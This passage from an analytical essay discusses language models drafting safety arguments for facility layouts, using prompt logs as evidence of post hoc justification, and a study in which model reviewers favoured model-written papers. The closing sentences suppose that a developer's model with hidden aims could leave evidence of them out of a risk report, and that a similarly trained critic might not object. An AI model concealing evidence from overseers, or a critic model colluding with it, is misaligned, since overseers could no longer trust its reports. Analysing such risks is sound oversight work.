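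Faster drafting could also make early arguments more practical. Suppose an engineer needs 30 days to write an argument by hand, but only five to check and correct a model's draft. Arguments for all three layouts would take 90 days by hand and 15 with the model, so the board could have all three before it chose. Comparing them would also help the board find weak reasoning. If the argument for C lists its short evacuation route as a benefit and the argument for B omits B's even shorter one, the board can ask why.

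The company would need to keep the prompts and drafts to show that it used the model this way. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats the drafting tool as a source of hazards, including unlogged requests to the model and reports sent out with unresolved errors. Logs could also show why a document was written, which inspectors can rarely observe. For example, a dated prompt that reads "justify layout C" is better evidence of a post hoc justification than anything in the finished text.

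When one model writes an argument and another criticises it, the critic may favour the argument because it is model-written. *LLM-REVal* (2025) examined the 15 pairs of research papers with the largest differences in score, and found that model reviewers had rated the model-written papers about 0.8 points higher on average than the human-written ones. Those pairs were extreme cases, so they do not show how large the preference usually is. There is a further risk if a frontier AI developer uses its own model to draft a risk report. If the model had hidden aims, it could leave out the evidence that would expose them, and a critic trained in the same way might not object.
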